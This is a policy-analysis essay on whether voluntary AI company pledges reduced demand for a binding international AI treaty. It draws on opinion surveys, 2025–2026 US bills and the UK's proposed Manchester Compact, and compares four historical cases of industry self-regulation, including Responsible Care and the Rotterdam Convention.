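In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people chose between pairs of proposals. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a 12-point preference for safety. Their preferences for government over company rule-making, and for international over national rules, were much weaker, at only about 51.5% to 48.5% each.

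These averages somewhat understate the preferences. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same value for a given feature, so that feature could not decide the choice, which pulled the average towards an even split. Among pairs that differed, the implied split is about 60 to 40 for safety and 53 to 47 for international rules, so the preference for international rules is still small.

Preferences also varied by country and subject. Respondents in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules, while those in China and the United States showed no such preference. The international option was most popular for military AI. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States clearly supported government rule-making, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms. When people rated the proposals separately on a seven-point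 scale, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint.

A single survey from December 2025 cannot show whether demand for binding institutions fell after the 2023 pledges. It does suggest that most people who want AI regulated do not mind much whether a national or an international body does it. An American who would accept either would have been satisfied by a good federal law and had little reason to press for a treaty, even if no company had promised anything. On this evidence, the public is more likely to accept domestic legislation than company pledges as a substitute for a treaty. However, the experiment did not mention inspections or penalties, and respondents could have taken "international" regulation to mean anything from a treaty to a common standard.

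### Appeals, bills and official proposals

Most of the effort to get binding rules comes from campaigners, scientists, company leaders and legislators. Their main proposals since 2023 differ in whether they would be binding and whether they would apply in more than one country.

| Date | Proposal | Binding? | International? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2023 | Agency modelled on the IAEA (OpenAI, then Guterres) | Yes | Yes |
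| Autumn 2023 | Draft treaty by forecasters; worldwide cap on computing power | Yes | Yes |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and policy dialogue | No | Yes |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Yes | Yes |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Yes | Left open |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | No, a US law |
| Late 2026 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Yes, to different degrees | No, US laws |
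| 30 November 2026 | Manchester Compact | Not as proposed | Yes |

Much of the organised opposition to self-regulation in 2023 wanted something other than a treaty. A group of American non-profits that included AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected voluntary promises and wanted the government to enforce existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection, according to PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*. In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, warned a week before the Bletchley summit that companies would "mark their own homework". IPPR's *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023) proposed global cooperation built on strong national supervision. An international agency was not these groups' main aim, so the pledges were unlikely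 to make them stop asking for one.

After the autumn of 2023, prominent appeals for a binding international body became rarer for nearly two years. Of the available evidence, this lull best fits the claim that the pledges took the place of binding institutions, because it covers the Seoul summit and the months when the pledges had most credibility. The appeals did not stop entirely, since ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a detailed plan for a treaty and new international institutions, in October 2024. The lull may also have occurred because the UN's advisory body was considering an agency until September 2024, which gave people who wanted one a reason to wait for its report.

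The appeals returned in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced international limits that AI must never cross. CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris declaration on shutting systems down, was one of the organisers. As of early December 2026, governments had made no such agreement. A month after the red lines appeal, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition. Many signatories probably had international rules in mind, because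 a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, but the statement they signed does not request a treaty.

These appeals returned after the companies had missed the Seoul deadline, which fits the second half of the timing test. But the organisers had stronger reasons than broken promises. Models had become much more capable, and the Trump administration had abandoned its predecessor's approach to safety.

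In the United States, demand turned into bills for national law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Together, the bills would have the US government do most of what OpenAI wanted in 2023 from an international authority.

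The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would still be a national law, and Congress had passed none of these bills by 4 December.

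The British proposal is international but much softer. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 cannot make binding law, so the compact would not be binding unless governments later turned it into a treaty. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact may therefore delay a binding rule, but it would be an agreement between governments, and the rule it delayed would be domestic.

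### What else could explain the timing

Most of these polls measured people's preferences but not how much they cared. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in 2023 that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues. A later Fox News poll found that 69% of voters under 30 and 84% of those aged 65 or over considered regulating AI urgent, but people readily call something urgent when a pollster raises it. A pledge could leave stated support at 72% and still make supporters less likely to write to a legislator or give money. There is little evidence of how much effort supporters made in 2023. By 2026 a good deal of money was available, and the $80 million that Public First had raised by June went towards American elections and laws.

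Opinion also reacts to what governments do. YouGov asked whether AI should be *more* regulated, and Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, so the answers depend on how much regulation people think already exists. Someone whose ideal level of regulation never changed could have answered "about right" under Biden's executive order and "too little" after Trump revoked it. In the Annenberg survey, taken under a Republican president, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, which is consistent with this. Deregulation in Washington may therefore explain some of the rise in demand between 2024 and 2026, and that part would have happened whether or not companies kept their promises.

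Comparing public support for regulation at different dates cannot show whether the pledges reduced it, because support can rise steeply and still end up lower than it would have been without them. If support would have reached 77% by September 2024 without the pledges and reached 72% with them, the pledges lowered it by 5 points. The YouGov series could rule this out only if a similar country had received the same news about AI without the pledges, but they made news in every country with a large AI industry.

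Polls are least informative about officials, whose attention was the scarcest resource. The period that mattered lasted only 15 months, from June 2023, when Guterres endorsed an agency, to September 2024, when his advisory body decided not to recommend one. In those months a few dozen people in foreign ministries and leaders' offices decided whether to spend their time on codes, summits or a treaty, and they could have changed course even if public opinion stayed the same.

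Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, said at the time that momentum to regulate had been "diverted into a closed door industry-dominated process". They were referring to the nine "insight forums" that US senators organised to hear from company leaders and other experts, so their complaint concerned Congress and national law. To find out whether the pledges diverted momentum from a treaty, historians would need the diaries, staffing plans and internal memos of the governments involved, above all those of the White House and the British prime minister's office in the second half of 2023.

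## Earlier cases in which industry codes replaced or preceded treaties

Government papers on the AI pledges will probably stay closed for years, but for some older industry codes, negotiators have given interviews and confidential messages have become public. In the four cases here, governments abandoned a UN code for multinational companies, Germany postponed a tax, a chemical industry programme stayed voluntary, and a voluntary procedure for trade in dangerous chemicals became a treaty.

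### The UN code for multinational companies

In 1972 Chile's president, Salvador Allende, complained to the UN General Assembly that the American company ITT had interfered in Chilean politics. Many newly independent countries already distrusted multinational companies, and in 1974 the Assembly called for an international code of conduct. Negotiations began in January 1977. Developing countries wanted binding rules for companies, while the rich countries, where most of the companies were based, mainly wanted rules on how governments treat foreign investors.

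By then the rich countries had a voluntary alternative. The OECD adopted guidelines for multinational companies in 1976, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a declaration on labour standards in 1977. Sauvant (2014), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, explains that each took less than a year and a half to negotiate because trade unions, worried about jobs moving abroad, pressed friendly governments to act. Once the unions had these texts, they put less pressure on governments. Kari Tapiola, who had represented unions at the OECD, later called the guidelines a "pre-emptive strike" against the UN code.

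This fits the substitution claim well, since a group that wanted international rules got voluntary ones and then pressed less hard. But Sauvant, who worked in the UN office that serviced the talks, puts more weight on other causes. The guidelines also helped the negotiators, because rich countries had already accepted much of what the code would ask of companies. By 1982 negotiators had fully agreed on two-thirds of its 71 provisions. They still disagreed mainly about the treatment of investors, including compensation for nationalised property and access to international arbitration.

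Then the countries' interests changed. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher favoured free markets and opposed rules for companies. After the debt crisis of 1982, developing countries needed foreign investment and became less eager to restrain investors. Rich countries also turned to bilateral treaties to protect their companies. These treaties let investors take a government to binding arbitration, and their number grew from 131 in 1980 to 1,862 by the end of the 1990s. They were binding international law, but they placed no duties on companies and protected the firms that the UN had set out to regulate.

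In *Codifying Corporate Accountability*, Collins (1990) named the United States as the main obstacle to an agreement. In May 1990 the chair of the talks, Miguel Marin-Bosch of Mexico, put wording suggested by the American and British delegates into the draft, and they still rejected it. In March 1991, the US government told its embassies to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations". Consultations in July 1992 showed that neither rich nor developing countries wanted to continue, and the UN formally ended the effort a year later.

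The voluntary guidelines also probably did not prevent a treaty. The negotiators never settled whether the code would be binding, but according to Sauvant they tacitly expected it to be voluntary. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, supported agreed principles for companies but said that a binding treaty did not seem possible in the near future. Workers' representatives proposed a binding ILO convention in 1976, but the proposal quickly failed.

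The UN then favoured voluntary measures. In 2000 it launched the Global Compact, under which companies promise to respect principles on human rights, labour and the environment. In 2011 its Human Rights Council endorsed the also non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. But in 2014 Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the Council to open talks on a binding treaty, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU's members on the Council voted against, and more than ten years of talks have not produced a treaty. Demand for binding rules evidently persisted through decades of voluntary ones, but it was strongest in countries that were home to few of the largest companies.

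### German industry's climate declaration

Germany is the clearest example of an industry offering a pledge to avoid a law. In late 1994 the government was preparing to host a UN climate conference in Berlin and needed to show progress on its promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions by a quarter. It threatened industry with a carbon and energy tax and an ordinance on the use of waste heat. In March 1995, a few weeks before the conference, 15 industry associations pledged to cut emissions per unit of output by "up to 20%" from 1987 levels by 2005.

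Companies joined mainly because they expected the declaration to keep the tax and the ordinance from coming into force, according to the European Environment Agency's *Germany*, a case study based on interviews with the parties. Some associations held back because they feared they would make the promise and get the tax anyway. The government wanted to spare an industry that was already paying for German reunification.

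The promise required little of industry. "Up to 20%" could mean almost nothing, and the 1995 text included no monitoring. The associations revised it in 1996, but Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that they had already met most of their commitments for 2005 in 1994 and 1995. Some of the reduction came from closing or refurbishing old factories in eastern Germany, which would have happened without any climate policy.

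Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, tested the cement industry's promise, the only one for which they had enough earlier data. They fitted a straight line to the fuel the industry used per kilogram of cement from 1974 to 1995. The line falls by about 20 kilojoules a year and, extended to 2005, reaches about 2,780. The industry had promised 2,800, roughly what its existing trend would have delivered. The pledge may still have had some effect, because companies usually make the easiest savings first and the trend might not have continued by itself. But an outsider could not have distinguished the pledge from business as usual, which is what Böhringer and Frondel expect when an industry sets its own targets.

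Public criticism improved the declaration. In 1996 the associations replaced "up to 20%" with a firm 20% measured from 1990, and an independent research institute began to verify the results. In 2000 the associations raised the target to 28%. In return, the government agreed to postpone regulation and to take industry's contribution into account in its ecological tax, according to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*.

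A new government introduced the tax in 1999, four years after the first declaration. The pledge probably helped to delay the tax and soften it for industry, but it cannot explain the whole delay, because the idea had been under negotiation for about ten years. Industry's own federation was not sure the matter was closed, and in November 1995 it issued a joint statement with its Japanese counterpart, Keidanren (1995), again arguing against an energy tax and for voluntary agreements. Germany was not unusual in this. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several OECD countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes and other regulation.

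The German pledge did not prevent a treaty. The Berlin conference started the talks that produced the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for industrial countries. In theory, a pledge aimed at domestic law can also make a treaty less likely, but here governments went ahead with the treaty while setting aside the tax. They could do both because Kyoto bound states and let each choose how to meet its limits. A treaty that sent inspectors into AI companies would leave a government much less room to protect its industry.

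### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company suffered from its competitors' accidents. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The programme had begun in Canada, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

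The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. As with the Seoul commitments, each company set its own targets and judged its own progress. The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this weak enforcement, because it often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

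In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner, using official records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. At the start of the period, members polluted more than expected.

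Members did not improve faster than non-members afterwards. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming the programme had done harm.

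The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that stayed out. If so, a pledge could do some good without changing the conduct of those who signed it, and a simple comparison of members with non-members would understate its benefit.

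King and Lenox did not test whether Responsible Care displaced any law. The trade association had long aimed to protect its members from harmful regulation. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust, which fits the idea that companies act when they feel threatened. But in 1986, three years before the industry launched its programme, Congress had already responded to Bhopal with a law requiring factories to report their toxic releases. King and Lenox used those reports to test the programme. AI developers publish no comparable figures that go back to before July 2023.

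King and Lenox contrasted the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body of American reactor operators. The institute had a strong government regulator behind it and twice gave that regulator its own assessment of an operator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. Chemical companies later moved in this direction. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

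### The import procedure that became a treaty

In the 1980s, companies could export pesticides that their own governments had banned to countries that often had no means of checking them. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme issued guidelines on chemicals in 1987. Hough traces the 1985 code to the shock of the Bhopal disaster. In 1989 the two agencies added a procedure called prior informed consent, in which a government receives information about a chemical that other countries have banned or severely restricted, then decides whether to allow imports.

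Nine years later the procedure became law. Officials at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a legally binding instrument by 2000, according to the Rotterdam Convention secretariat's history of the negotiations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Rotterdam Convention* notes that the summit's wording was more cautious and mentioned "possible mandatory applications". But the wording gave supporters a date to work towards. The governing bodies of the two UN agencies ordered negotiations in 1994 and 1995. Talks ran from March 1996 to March 1998, governments adopted the treaty in Rotterdam that September, and it came into force in February 2004.

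The negotiators had several advantages. Governments knew roughly what they were agreeing to, because the treaty turned an existing procedure into law. Two UN agencies already ran the procedure and could organise the talks. Importing countries wanted the rule because they lacked the laboratories and inspectors to protect themselves. The rule also put little burden on exporters, since it required them to provide information and respect an importer's decision but did not ban the chemicals.

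Industry probably came to see advantages in a uniform rule too. The European Community had made the procedure compulsory for its own exporters in 1992, which gave European companies a reason to want competitors elsewhere to have the same duties. Members of the US Congress had proposed banning the export of pesticides that were illegal in the United States, and a single procedure that let trade continue was easier to accept than a ban.

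Even so, delegates missed their goal of finishing by the end of 1997. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 March 1998* (1998) remarked on the difficulty of the "seemingly simple task" of making a voluntary procedure binding. The resulting treaty is also fairly weak. Its members took 15 years to adopt a mechanism for dealing with countries that break the rules, and did so only by a vote, in 2019, according to SPREP, the Pacific region's environment programme. The campaign group PAN UK, in *Unblocking the Rotterdam Convention* (2023), complained that a small number of members were blocking the addition of hazardous chemicals to the list. Making a pledge binding therefore does not guarantee that anyone will enforce it or keep it up to date.

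### Five conditions and the AI pledges

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might affect whether voluntary rules lead to binding ones. For the UN code, the voluntary measure is the OECD guidelines.

| Condition | UN code | German declaration | Responsible Care | Chemical imports | AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding text already under negotiation | Code planned, but probably voluntary | Tax and ordinance under discussion | No specific text identified | No; talks began seven years later | No draft for an inspectorate |
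| Deadline or review | Periodic reviews from 1979 | Targets for 2005; revised in 1996 and 2000 | Annual self-assessment | Rio's target date of 2000 | Frameworks due by February 2025; no date for a treaty |
| Monitoring | Unions could raise cases | Outside institute from 1996 | Outside checks added later | UN agencies ran the procedure | Mostly independent researchers; auditors promised for December 2026 |
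| Industry wanted uniform law | Only to protect investments | No | No clear sign | Probably, by the mid-1990s | Some leading developers by 2026 |
| Disaster or scandal | ITT in Chile | None | Bhopal | Bhopal | No disaster before the pledges; a break-in in July 2026 |
| Outcome | Abandoned in 1992 | Tax delayed until 1999 | Still voluntary | Treaty in 1998 | No agency by December 2026 |

When a binding text is under negotiation, an industry can offer voluntary commitments in exchange for dropping it. German companies knew which tax they wanted to avoid, and the government told them what they had to do to avoid it. In July 2023 no government had drafted a treaty on AI inspections, so AI companies could not have made the same kind of bargain. If their pledges did displace an inspectorate, they did so by keeping governments from starting work on one, which would leave far less of a record than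 the German bargain did.

The Rio deadline mattered because it was addressed to governments. The AI pledges have set deadlines only for companies, and none included a year by which governments should decide whether to make the promises internationally binding. Campaigners proposed such a date when they called for red lines by the end of 2026, but governments had not adopted it. A summit that wanted to follow the Rotterdam example could easily include a deadline for governments in its next declaration.

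Monitoring seems more likely to improve pledges than to turn them into law. The German declaration gained an outside verifier within a year, and the chemical industry adopted third-party checks after more than a decade. Both changes followed public criticism, but neither produced a binding rule. Complaints under the OECD guidelines had a similar effect. Unions, and later campaign groups, filed about 300 between 2000 and 2013, and governments strengthened the guidelines several times, but there is still no penalty for ignoring them. The auditors whom AI companies promised to hire in December 2026 may make the pledges more credible without making a treaty more likely.

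Since 2023, the AI pledges have moved furthest on one condition, industry's wish for uniform law. Several leading developers now want rules that also bind their competitors, and state laws in California and New York give them a practical reason to want a national standard. However, a national standard would not bind developers in China. The comparison with chemical exporters is also limited, because they could keep selling under the Rotterdam procedure wherever the importing country agreed, while an AI inspectorate might stop a company from releasing its most valuable product anywhere.

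The Bhopal disaster preceded both the chemical industry's own programme, which stayed voluntary, and the import procedure, which became a treaty. A disaster can create demand for action without determining whether companies or governments lead the response. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious but had nothing like Bhopal's death toll. It came three years after the first pledges, and its effect on international rules may not be visible yet.

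The two responses to Bhopal also differed in who wrote them and for whom, which may matter more than any of the five conditions. A trade association wrote Responsible Care for its members, while UN agencies wrote the import procedure for governments. When supporters wanted to make the procedure binding, they already had the right participants and an organisation to convene them. The closest AI equivalent to the import procedure is the G7 code with its reporting system at the OECD, which governments wrote after the White House pledges. The pledges themselves look more like Responsible Care. On this comparison, they could lead to a treaty only if governments first turned them into an arrangement of their own, and the G7's version leaves out China.

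### How far four cases can go

Four cases are too few to determine which of the five conditions matters most, since five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Two of the cases also involve the same industry and the same accident, so they are not independent. All four were chosen because their outcomes are well known and differ from one another. Few historians study voluntary codes that changed nothing, and counting those codes could make both displacement and progress towards a treaty look rarer.

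Two of the cases also compare only loosely with the AI question, since the German pledge delayed only a national tax and no one can show that Responsible Care replaced any particular law or treaty. The UN code is the only case in which governments tried and failed to reach an international agreement, and that agreement would probably have been voluntary.

The cases still show that voluntary promises can be followed by binding rules or can delay them. The voluntary import procedure later became a treaty, whereas German companies signed in order to avoid a tax and then avoided it for four years.

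The import procedure took nine years to become a treaty and almost 15 to come into force, even though UN agencies ran it and its rule was fairly undemanding. On the same schedule, counted from the company commitments of July 2023, an AI treaty would be adopted in 2032 and come into force in 2038. The absence of a treaty in 2026 is weak evidence against the claim that voluntary commitments are a stepping stone to one. But such a slow process would be of little use if AI surpasses human experts within a few years, as some developers expect.
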